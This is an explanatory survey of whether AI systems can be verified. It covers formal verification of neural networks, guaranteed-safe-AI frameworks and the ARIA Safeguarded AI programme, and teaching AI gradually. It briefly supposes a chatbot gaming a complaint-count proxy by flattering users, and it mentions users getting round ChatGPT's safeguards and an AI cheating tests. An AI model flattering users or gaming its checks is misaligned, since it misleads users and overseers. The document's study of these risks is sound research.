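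Whether people can correct a system in use depends on what they use it for. A chatbot's developer can keep changing it while perhaps millions of people talk to it, which is how Parnas thought software became reliable. A network that must work in its first real emergency, like the missile defence, can't be corrected through real use beforehand.

Parnas also thought that the rule-based AI programs of his day would fail in ways nobody could foresee, because their developers added a new rule whenever they found a case that the old rules did not handle. Training a neural network also fits the system to one example after another, but it produces no rules that anyone can read.

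### Parts without separate meanings

Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, applies a general form of the argument to neural networks by arguing that they lack compositionality. A system is compositional if people can understand it from the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together, without looking inside the parts. Engineers depend on this property when they check a program one module at a time. Each unit in a neural network follows a precise formula, but Boiten argues that the formulas and connections explain little about what the whole network does.

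Without compositionality, testers cannot work part by part, and they also lose a standard measure of how thorough their tests are. In an ordinary program, they can count the instructions their tests have run, and any instruction not yet run is a known gap. In most networks, a single input passes through every layer, so the same count reaches 100 per cent almost immediately and no longer measures thoroughness. Repairs are also harder to contain, because retraining a network to remove one error changes weights that serve many other purposes and may introduce new errors that are hard to find.

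Boiten concludes that professionals should not use current AI in any serious application, except as a component whose errors the rest of the system can reliably detect. He would welcome compositional networks but expects them to be hard to build. He overstates his case when he writes that today's systems have no internal structure that relates meaningfully to their function, since researchers have found some circuits with identifiable functions.

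A network's arithmetic, unlike its meaning, can be checked in parts. Suppose two units produce values a and b, each between 0 and 2, and a unit in the next layer computes max(0, 3a − b). Its value must lie between 0 and 6, whatever a and b stand for. If training has made a and b always equal, however, the last unit computes 2a, which never exceeds 4. The limit of 6 is still correct, but it is loose because it ignores how a and b vary together, and the looseness can grow with every layer. In a deep network, such interactions between parts can leave a valid proof too weak to be useful.

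### Explanations too long for anyone to read

Human comprehension may also limit how fully people can understand an AI system. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for some decisions of highly advanced AI, no explanation will be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. He gives the example of a network that uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. An explanation that includes only the two most important facts is inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed, while one that includes all the facts and weights is just a copy of the network. If the network had 100 billion weights, a person reading one per second would need more than 3,000 years to finish.

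Yampolskiy supports this with a counting argument. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He infers that some decisions have no complete explanation shorter than the data and model behind them. The counting is correct, but it concerns strings in general, most of which have no pattern. Networks are trained on text or pictures that are full of patterns, and the argument does not show that the resulting weights have no shorter description. An explanation of one decision also need not cover everything the model might do with other inputs. If a mortgage applicant wants to know whether her age made the difference, the bank can run the model again with a different age.

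His argument from the length of proofs is more persuasive. To justify a queen sacrifice in chess, a player must show that it wins against every possible reply. People can follow the justification if the sacrifice leads to checkmate in a few moves, but not if there are billions of branches. Mathematicians already have proofs of that size. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about colouring whole numbers with a computer proof that filled 200 terabytes. Nobody could read it in a lifetime, but a computer can check every step. To rely on the result, people must understand the statement it proves and trust the checking program, but they do not have to understand the proof.

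It may still be possible to verify an AI system even if Yampolskiy is right that people can't fully understand it. He also accepts that people can fully explain simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, and can partly explain some others.

### Systems that people may have to run to predict

Systems can be hard to predict even when their parts are very simple, so size is not the only source of difficulty. In *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology* (2007), Richard Loosemore argued that it can be virtually impossible to derive a complex system's behaviour from the rules that govern its parts. He concluded that if intelligence depends on this kind of complexity, researchers cannot work out on paper which mechanisms will produce it. He advised them to stay close to what is known about human thought, build many variations and test how each one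 behaves.

Loosemore wrote about designing an intelligent system, not certifying one. Training largely avoids his design problem because it adjusts the parts by measuring the behaviour of the whole, so nobody has to derive them. The problem remains for someone who already has the weights and wants to predict the network's behaviour. Loosemore's argument is a reason to expect this to be difficult, but he generalised from known complex systems and did not prove that every behaviour of every such system is impossible to derive.

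In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram gave a more exact version of the idea, which he called computational irreducibility. Someone who drops a ball can calculate where it will be after two seconds without working through every instant in between. A process is computationally irreducible if no such shortcut exists, so finding its later state takes about as much work as running it step by step.

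Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest consist of a row of cells, each black or white, that all change at once according to their own colour and the colours of their two neighbours. Under the rule numbered 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Under rule 30, a cell's next colour depends on two conditions: whether its left neighbour is black, and whether the cell itself or its right neighbour (or both) is black. The cell becomes black if exactly one of these conditions holds. Starting from a single black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the two rules give:

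| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut, because its black cells follow the same rule as the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle. Each number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, so it is odd if exactly one of those two is odd, and even otherwise. At step n, a cell x places from the centre is therefore black if the binomial coefficient C(n, (n + x)/2) is odd, and white if the coefficient is even or if n + x is odd. C(n, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in n, which is quick to check.

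For example, for the cell 40 places to the right of the centre at step 1,000, k is (1,000 + 40)/2, or 520. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 520 is 1000001000. The first number has a 1 in both places where the second does, so the cell is black. We can therefore find the cell's colour by comparing ten pairs of digits instead of running the automaton for 1,000 steps.

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the centre column of rule 30, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Finding its millionth entry by direct simulation takes hundreds of billions of cell updates. The column looks so irregular that Wolfram used it to generate random numbers. The two rules are about equally simple to state, and nothing in their wording shows that one has a shortcut and the other may not. The lack of a known shortcut for rule 30 does not prove that none exists, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling the question.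 Failure to find a shortcut for a neural network is likewise only weak evidence that there is none.

Irreducibility hardly matters for a single answer from a network, because a developer can quickly run the network to get it. Verification, however, requires a shortcut that covers all possible questions. An AI agent that works for weeks is more like rule 30, because each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next one. A developer may have no better way to find out what the agent will have done by the end than to let it act, in a simulation or in the world.

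### Unpredictable in detail, but within limits

People can still prove general facts about a process they cannot predict in detail. Under rule 30, a white cell with two white neighbours stays white, so the pattern spreads by at most one cell per step in each direction. At step one million, every cell more than a million places from the centre is white. People can know this without running the automaton, whether or not there is a shortcut for computing the centre column.

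A gas also combines disorder in its parts with order in the whole. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody can predict any one molecule's path for long. Engineers can still calculate the pressure accurately from the temperature and the amount of gas. The pressure is steady because so many molecules strike the walls, more or less independently, that their effects average out.

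Averaging is less reassuring for a neural network because training coordinates its parts. They are not independent, and an attacker can look for the rare input on which their effects add up instead of cancelling. Conservation of energy is a better model for a safety guarantee. The total energy of the gas in a sealed, insulated container stays the same however the molecules are arranged or collide, so the conclusion does not depend on averages.

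Complexity is therefore a much stronger objection to complete prediction than to proving one chosen property. But a property may be simple to state and still be too hard to prove or disprove. One example is whether the centre column of rule 30 ever contains 100 white cells in a row. If the column behaves like a series of coin tosses, the first such run should take about 2.5 × 10³⁰ steps to appear. Nobody could run the automaton for that long, and no amount of running it could show that such a run never appears.

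Neural networks raise both kinds of question. If a controller's final step caps its speed commands, they stay within the limit whatever the weights are. But whether a language model will ever give working instructions for a weapon depends on the details of billions of weights, and the model's architecture gives no reason to expect that it never will. To guarantee that it won't, someone would have to find a reason in the weights or design the system so that there is one.

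## The view that AI can be built so that it can be verified

Supporters of this view argue that developers can decide at the outset what a system must be proved to do, and then build only systems that allow such a proof. They accept that no checker works for every program and that people may never fully understand a large network, but they reply that developers do not have to build arbitrary programs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that building systems this way is the only path to guaranteed control over AI with broad human-level abilities. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) develop the idea into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

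Dalrymple and colleagues compare today's AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges of the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. AI developers still depend mostly on tests. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

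The approach that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the model, and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. The AI system may be a neural network that nobody understands.

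Suppose a network drives a delivery robot along a corridor towards a wall d metres away. Each second, the network proposes a step of s metres. The world model assumes that the robot travels at most 0.1 metres further than commanded and stays still when told to stop. The specification requires that d never falls below zero. A small checking program allows a step only if s + 0.1 ≤ d, and otherwise orders a stop. After an allowed step, the distance to the wall is at least d − (s + 0.1), which is not negative, and a stop leaves the distance unchanged. The robot therefore never hits the wall, however long it runs and whatever weights the network has.

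The checking program works like the output filter that Melo and colleagues proposed, but it can use the world model to check an output's consequences as well as the output itself. Dalrymple and colleagues think the world model is essential because, without one, a verifier can establish only that certain inputs lead to certain outputs, but people usually care about the effects of those outputs.

The three components can be more or less rigorous. At the weak end, a developer might use a second unexplained neural network to simulate the world, ask people whether the results look safe, and run some tests. At the strong end, specialists would audit the world model or derive it from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers in eleven grades and regard only the top three as strong enough. The lowest of these three requires a verifier that can calculate how much of the range of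 possible situations it has not yet covered. The next requires a reliable limit on the probability of failure, and the highest also requires a proof short enough for people to read.

Many world models would have to include people, whose behaviour nobody can predict accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier should prove that the specification holds for all of them. For example, if the model allows pedestrians to walk in any direction at up to two metres per second, a robot can avoid everywhere they could reach without knowing where they want to go. However, a robot that follows this rule may be so cautious in a crowd that it never moves.

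### Software that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want computers to require such proofs automatically. They build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Under his scheme, a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to hardware that can't run any program without an acceptable proof, and to machines that check a proof before taking a physical action.

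They apply the idea to a terrorist group that wants AI to help it make and spread a virus. The design software would not produce a sequence without a proof that it was safe for humans, the chips would not run uncertified AI programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not operate without their own proofs. The group would have to get past all of these barriers.

For the most powerful systems, Tegmark and Omohundro would use neural networks to discover useful methods and help find proofs, but the program that people run would usually be ordinary code. They consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily. The work has four steps: discovering the method, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Machine learning already beats human programmers at discovering methods for tasks such as translation. Tegmark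 and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and regard the last two steps as the hard ones.

This plan replaces the problem of verifying billions of weights with that of turning what the network has learned into code. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI can write the code directly or recover it by reverse-engineering the network. Dalrymple and colleagues do not require this conversion. In their framework, a network can stay in the finished system if the verifier can check either its actions, as in the corridor, or its arithmetic.

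### Bounds and cases in a two-unit network

A very small network is enough to show how a verifier checks the arithmetic. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the specification requires y never to exceed 2.5. Bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries the limits on the inputs forward through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₂. Adding the two upper limits shows that y is at most 4, which is not enough to prove the specification. The limit is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and h₂ is then 0.

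A verifier can tighten the limit by carrying forward straight-line bounds instead of single numbers. When z is between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is never above the line z/2 + 1, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding these cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁ + 2. The limit on y is therefore 3, which is tighter but still not tight enough.

Case splitting gives the exact answer. Each unit is either on, when it passes its sum forward, or off, when it outputs zero. With two units there are four cases:

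| h₁ | h₂ | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x₁ | 2 |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Off | On | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

Each formula is linear, so the verifier can find each maximum quickly by linear programming. The largest value of y is 2, so the network meets the specification. If the specification had set the limit at 1.5, the same search would have found the counterexample x₁ = x₂ = 1, which gives y = 2.

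Every extra unit can double the number of cases. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and such growth is expected for an NP-complete problem. Verifiers keep the number down by combining the methods. They split one unit, recalculate the bounds for each half, and stop working on a half as soon as its bounds prove the property there. They also don't need to split a unit that is on, or off, for every permitted input. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.2, both units are always on, so the verifier has only one case to check. In that case y equals 2x₁, which cannot exceed 1.2.

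### From aircraft advice to transformers

The best-known early success was with neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had trained 45 small networks, each with 300 units, to replace the system's very large table of advice. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn. In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who had proved that this kind of checking is NP-complete, used their verifier Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property was that a network should not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Reluplex proved many of the properties and found inputs that violated others, but some checks ran out of time.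 Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, later proposed guaranteed safe AI with Dalrymple and others.

The inputs to ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so engineers can write "straight ahead and approaching" as limits on five numbers. Nobody can write a similar formula for "this picture contains a pedestrian" using pixel brightness. For image networks, researchers therefore usually check robustness. They take one picture that the network labels correctly and try to prove that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. Such a proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but they are all nearly identical to the first, so it does not show that the network will recognise a pedestrian in an unrelated picture.

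Since 2020 an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers on shared sets of networks and properties. By 2022 its problems included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. However, the number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how much anyone has proved about it. If the permitted changes to a picture are tiny enough, most units stay on or stay off for all of them, as both units did in the narrow example above, so the verifier has few cases to check.

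Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input. The result curves instead of bending at a single point, so splitting units into on and off no longer leaves straight-line formulas. Verifiers instead enclose the curves between straight lines, which makes the bounds looser. In 2020 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues used such bounds on small transformers that classify short texts, and proved that limited changes to the numbers representing one or two words would not alter the label. VNN-COMP introduced small image transformers in 2023, with fewer than 100,000 weights. Both cases involved proving that one label would not change. A proof about a chatbot's conduct would have to cover long, varied conversations, and someone would first have to define that conduct.

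For a network that controls a machine over time, a verifier can sometimes replace a long simulation with a check of a single step. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, describes the search for mathematical objects called certificates, which make this possible. For example, suppose V measures how far a power grid is from its normal state. If every step reduces V by at least 10 per cent, whatever the current state, then after 50 steps V is below 0.6 per cent of its starting value. The verifier only has to prove that a single step from any state reduces V by that much. A second neural network can search for a suitable V, and it doesn't have to be trusted, because the verifier checks the V it finds. Not every controller has a certificate, but where one exists, it provides the kind of shortcut that a computationally irreducible process lacks.

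### A correct proof about the wrong world

The main objection to the programme is that a proof holds for a mathematical model, while the system operates in the world. For example, the checking program permits a step of 0.7 metres when the robot is 0.8 metres from the wall. If the corridor floor is icy and the robot slides half a metre too far, it would hit the wall even though the proof is still correct.

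Engineers meet this limit when they use formal verification. They used it to look for design errors in the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Such a proof can rule out faults in the design, but not a defective transistor or a failure in another part of the landing. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. For example, a proof that assumes perfect memory does not cover an attack possible on some chips, in which repeatedly reading one row of memory can change bits in the next row without any program writing to them.

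The difficulty grows when the proof has to cover a human body or a society. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can never make anything harmful would require knowing what any sequence could do inside a person. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a complete cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a deliberately minimal set of genes. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, most of them far more complicated. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect knowledge of the laws of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on the state of the cells it meets, which people would have to measure.

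Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a system provably meets its specification in the model, and the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The system should then meet the specification in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps and 37 per cent for 10,000. The calculation is sound, but someone has to estimate ε, including for situations that nobody has thought of, and that estimate will rest on experience instead of proof.

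They also argue that an AI can endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require accurate knowledge of the world. If an AI can have such knowledge, they reason, people should be able to build world models accurate enough for a safety proof. But an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a safety proof must cover everything that might go wrong. A model good enough for an attack may therefore be far too crude for a proof. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can audit.

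Dalrymple and colleagues' final reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful because engineers can monitor explicit assumptions. They suggest that a self-driving car should check during each journey whether its model's assumptions still hold, and hand over to a simpler backup system if they don't. The corridor robot could likewise detect ice by measuring how far it slides, but in the example its first slide would take it into the wall. Real-world tests have an advantage over any model, because a test drive in the rain includes every effect of the rain, even those that nobody has thought to write down.

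The proof may also not describe the machine the user is actually using. A chip may differ from its design, and a customer who reaches a chatbot over the internet cannot see which model is answering. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware is meant to help, but inspectors would still have to confirm that each factory had built it correctly.

### Why nobody can write "causes no harm" as a formula

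Tegmark and Omohundro write that people who want an AI never to lie, escape or invent bioweapons should run only versions that provably obey those requirements. Someone would first have to express each requirement as a formula. Großmann argues that whether advice is harmful can depend on facts outside the system, so a formula about a chatbot's text alone could not rule out harmful advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this example of a chatbot that should not give harmful advice. A formula for harmful advice would need an extremely detailed world model, and people would still dispute borderline cases of "harm". They consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but this needs a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. Another option is to use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of user complaints. A substitute may follow harm closely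 in normal conditions but stop doing so once a powerful system tries to satisfy it, since a chatbot could, for example, reduce complaints by flattering its users.

A developer could also use a neural network to define the difficult concept and write the rest of the specification in logic. For example, the specification might require a car to avoid everything that its camera network classifies as a person. The proof would not cover anyone the network missed. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend writing specifications for the whole system where possible. Engineers can require that the car not hit any object, without defining what each object looks like, but they still have to prove that the car can detect the objects.

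Even in a purely digital world, a requirement to harm nobody else is much harder to state than a requirement to work correctly. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but proving that it never triggers a fault in someone else's server would require a description of every server it might contact, including faults that no one has discovered.

### Limits on what a system may do

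Supporters can still use the method without the broad specification. Tegmark and Omohundro, and Dalrymple and colleagues, propose starting with requirements that people can already state exactly. A computer might provably reject anyone without valid credentials. A DNA synthesiser might provably block orders for the pathogens on a fixed list, and an AI chip might provably stop working after a set time or outside a permitted area. None of these requires a definition of harm. The list would not cover a new pathogen, but the synthesiser would still block orders for the listed ones, whichever AI sent them.

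In a programme called HACMS, the US defence research agency DARPA put formally verified software into real vehicles, including a helicopter. Ammann reports that the verified components, which included the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attempts by security experts to break them. However, this was conventional software, and the specification covered security, which engineers can define far more precisely than good behaviour.

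The British programme also moved towards narrow specifications. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, launched Safeguarded AI under Dalrymple's direction. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could control important systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

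Ammann, who succeeded him as director, writes that the programme moved the £18 million for specialised AI to tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that combine software with physical equipment. It let teams from the first round, such as one that models pharmaceutical supply chains, finish their work. The page now describes eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million, within a total budget of £59 million. They aim to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android devices.

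ARIA made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. It did not report that its teams had tried and failed to guarantee the safety of physical systems, so the change is not evidence that such guarantees are impossible. But the change means that the largest test of the original plan will not take place within the programme, which is due to end in late 2027.

Secure software does not make the AI that runs on it safe. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the use of AI to write verified software but said it could not replace work on AI safety. He also argued that developers who offered only verified tools could not compete with those offering generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues believe guaranteed systems can remain competitive. They may well be right about firewalls, since the buyer wants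 one well-defined service, but a general assistant is useful because nobody has to specify its tasks in advance.

### When AI writes the proofs

Cost has been the traditional obstacle to formal verification. The seL4 project took roughly 20 person-years to produce and verify a program of fewer than 10,000 lines. That was far more than the 500 lines Parnas had described in 1985, but most companies could not afford such an effort. AI may now lower the cost. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in a standard collection in 2020, and that a Meta system proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. In October 2026 OpenAI published new mathematical results with AI-written proofs that a computer could check.

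People need to trust only the program that checks such a proof, not the AI that writes it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect thoroughly. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple added that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case.

Some fault-free networks probably have no short proof that they are free of faults, even if an AI writes the proof. But when an AI writes new software, it can choose a design that is easy to verify and write the program and proof together. AI-written proofs are therefore likely to reduce the work of producing verified software much more than the work of verifying the weights of an already trained network. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's preference for ordinary code in the finished system, provided that ordinary code can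 do the job.

The specification problem remains, and it matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a program that sorts lists, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the AI can prove that it does. The programmer also needed to say that the output must contain the same items as the input. That omission is easy to spot, but the specification for a power grid or a medical device may run to thousands of conditions. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on those conditions and the assumptions behind them. Her programme is therefore also funding tools that help people find gaps in specifications, for example by showing them strange cases that the current wording would allow.

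## The view that a machine should be taught gradually, like a child

Parents teach children to be honest without writing honesty down as a formula. Supporters of gradual teaching want to develop AI in a similar way. They would start with a simple system, teach it in steps, correct its mistakes, and give it more freedom as they come to trust it. If this works, nobody has to write a complete specification in advance or check a finished network all at once.

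The proposal to teach a machine gradually, like a child, goes back to Alan Turing, who did not make it with safety in mind. His halting theorem also supports the case against a universal checker.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted a computer that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that this would take at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years to write a billion digits, even if they threw nothing away, so he looked for a quicker method.

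Turing reasoned that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. Programmers could therefore write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new, mostly blank notebook, and hoped that something so simple would be easy to program. He did not expect the first design to work. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Evolution also works by trying variations, but an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that should repair it.

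The simplest teaching method he described uses rewards and punishments. The machine becomes less likely to repeat whatever it did shortly before a punishment, and more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward. The machine does not need to feel anything. But this method is slow, because the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information the pupil can receive. Suppose a pupil has to discover a 200-word poem that a teacher could read aloud in about two minutes. If each word could be any of 1,024, and a yes-or-no answer at best halves the possibilities, the pupil needs at least ten answers per word, or 2,000 for the whole poem. A pupil that can only guess one word at a time might need up to 1,023 guesses for each.

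Turing therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels, through which the teacher could give information and orders in some language. The teacher would first use rewards to train the machine to obey the language, and would need far fewer of them afterwards. Turing sketched how this might work in a machine with built-in logic. The teacher types "Do your homework now", and the machine records that the teacher has said so. If it has also recorded that everything the teacher says is true, it can infer the order from the two records. The machine is built to act on any order it has classed as well established.

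Language models also learn from signals that carry very different amounts of information. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next word at every step, whereas reinforcement learning may produce only one score for a long attempt. This is one reason some of Turing's successors concentrate on pretraining.

Turing wrote that a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to some extent to predict what the machine will do. An example in the same paper suggests that such predictions can be hard. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage, took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its results to predict its output for an untried number. A machine that has learned to follow instructions should be more predictable than that program,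 but its good answers during teaching do not show how much more predictable.

He also remarked that learned processes never give completely certain results, because if they did, the machine could not unlearn them. This applies only while the machine is still learning, since a network with frozen weights can behave with perfect regularity. During teaching, the machine's behavior can change, which lets the teacher correct it but also rules out a lasting guarantee of how it will behave.

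### Early pupils and their teachers

Proudfoot's *Child machines* describes how Turing tried to teach a machine himself. He did this without a computer, by having a person follow the machine's rules with pencil and paper. The machine started with an incomplete program and filled the gaps with tentative instructions. A "pain" signal cancelled these instructions, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. Turing called the result disappointing. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching, and his method did not much resemble the way people teach children.

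Others had more success with smaller tasks. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger wrote a program that simulated a child on a shopping trip. It learned which shop stocked which goods, and later went straight to the right one. Donald Michie, who had discussed child machines with Turing during the war, built a machine in the 1960s that learned noughts and crosses. It consisted of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in the game, with coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose each move, then added beads of the same colours if the machine won and removed them if it lost. Anyone could open a box and count the beads to see what the machine was likely to do. A large neural network is hard to inspect because of how it stores what it has learned, not simply because it learns.

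The mathematician John von Neumann was more sceptical. Muehlenbein writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks* that von Neumann thought learning from a teacher would lead to an endless list of cases. Von Neumann's 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* supports this worry with an example. It is easy to say how to recognise a triangle with straight sides. One can then add triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their sides, or drawn only by shading, but the list keeps growing and its limits remain vague. He suggested that the simplest complete description of how people see such likenesses might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain.

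Von Neumann's argument has turned out to be a bigger problem for verification than for teaching. Neural networks have since learned to recognise objects in pictures they weren't trained on, so a teacher doesn't have to go through every case. A checker may still have to, because if the shortest full description of a concept is the network that has learned it, nobody can write a compact specification to compare the network with.

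Interest in education revived among researchers who hoped to build AGI. In 2009 Ben Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj proposed a preschool for early AGI systems, where researchers could also evaluate a system's intelligence and stage of development. Pei Wang, who designed a reasoning system called NARS, thought that education would shape a system's motives as well as its skills. In his account, a system begins with a few goals and derives others from them based on its experience. A derived goal can outlast the original, as when someone starts saving to buy a house and later keeps saving for its own sake. If so, designers can't determine a machine's eventual motives by choosing its first goals, and much of the responsibility passes to its teachers. Teachers can't fully determine those motives either, because the system will keep deriving new goals after the lessons end.

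In *Raising AI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett (2014) list nine ways for a tutor to help a machine learn. The tutor can give extra rewards along the way, split a task into parts, begin with easy versions, pick out situations the machine finds difficult, or take over its controls for a while. The tutor can also demonstrate the task, give step-by-step instructions, explain it beforehand, or do it with the machine.

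Bieger and colleagues tried seven of these methods on small programs that learned to cross a grid or solve a sliding puzzle. A program received 100 points for reaching the goal, and each step of delay reduced the value of those points by a quarter. The last move before the goal was worth 100, the one before it 75, and the 20th from the end about 0.4, so far from the goal, good and bad moves had almost the same value. A tutor could help by taking away a point for every bad move, or by starting the program next to the goal and moving the start further back as it improved. Both methods greatly reduced the number of steps the program needed to learn the task. They offered these results as illustrations that tutoring can help, and did not claim that it always does.

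They also warned that a tutor may teach the wrong thing. For example, a chess program that gets 10 points for winning and 3 for each capture can earn more by delaying a certain win to take four more pieces. Another danger is that some learning programs forget earlier tasks when they learn new ones. The tutor in these examples at least knew the correct answer and could see exactly when the pupil had reached it, whereas a tutor teaching honesty cannot see exactly when the pupil has become honest.

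### Model raising

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, apply the idea to large language models. They argue that conduct taught only in post-training remains superficial, that users can easily get round it, and that further training for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken it. They propose "model raising", which means rewriting the pretraining text so that the model learns values together with everything else.

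Ordinary pretraining text comes from a vast number of authors. Aydin and colleagues describe the result as a "mixture of personas", any of which the right prompt can bring out. They propose presenting all the text from the perspective of one narrator instead. For example, the model would read that "I" am reading *Moby Dick* today, followed by the book's opening. They hope that this "I" will become the role the model naturally returns to, and that it will tie the model's knowledge to its values.

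The narrator would also encounter facts as experiences. It might read the life of a scientist who falsified data, and notice how one lie made others necessary. It would take part in social life through scripted conversations with teachers, friends and relatives, such as a grandfather who explains the benefits of being kind. The material would be ordered by difficulty instead of shuffled. A course on honesty might start with simple definitions, go on to historical cases of corruption, and end with dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. Training would include the values from the first words, so undesirable characters would have less opportunity to develop.

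People could not rewrite trillions of words by hand, so Aydin and colleagues propose having an existing language model do it. That model's good conduct may be superficial, but they argue that this does little harm in a closed setting where nobody tries to mislead it. Nobody would have to define the values formally either, because the student model would absorb them from the text, as children absorb norms that nobody has spelled out. The closed setting protects the teacher model from malicious users but not from its own faults. If the teacher praises bad ideas a little too readily, that habit will appear in a great many lessons, and the student will learn it from the beginning.

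The comparison with a child is also weaker than it first appears, because nobody responds to what the student model itself would say. In the scripted conversations, the model learns to predict the narrator's lines, and the grandfather's replies are already written. Turing's teacher watched the pupil and reacted to its mistakes, whereas model raising, as described, only changes the training text. Developers could add this kind of feedback by stopping between stages to test the model and revise the next lessons.

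Aydin and colleagues offer a proposal without experiments of their own, though other researchers have run experiments on early values and on the order of training data. They accept that model raising may not be enough by itself, and suggest that it could add a layer of protection to current methods. They also acknowledge that a model with deep-rooted values would be harder to adapt to very different products, which many companies want to do.

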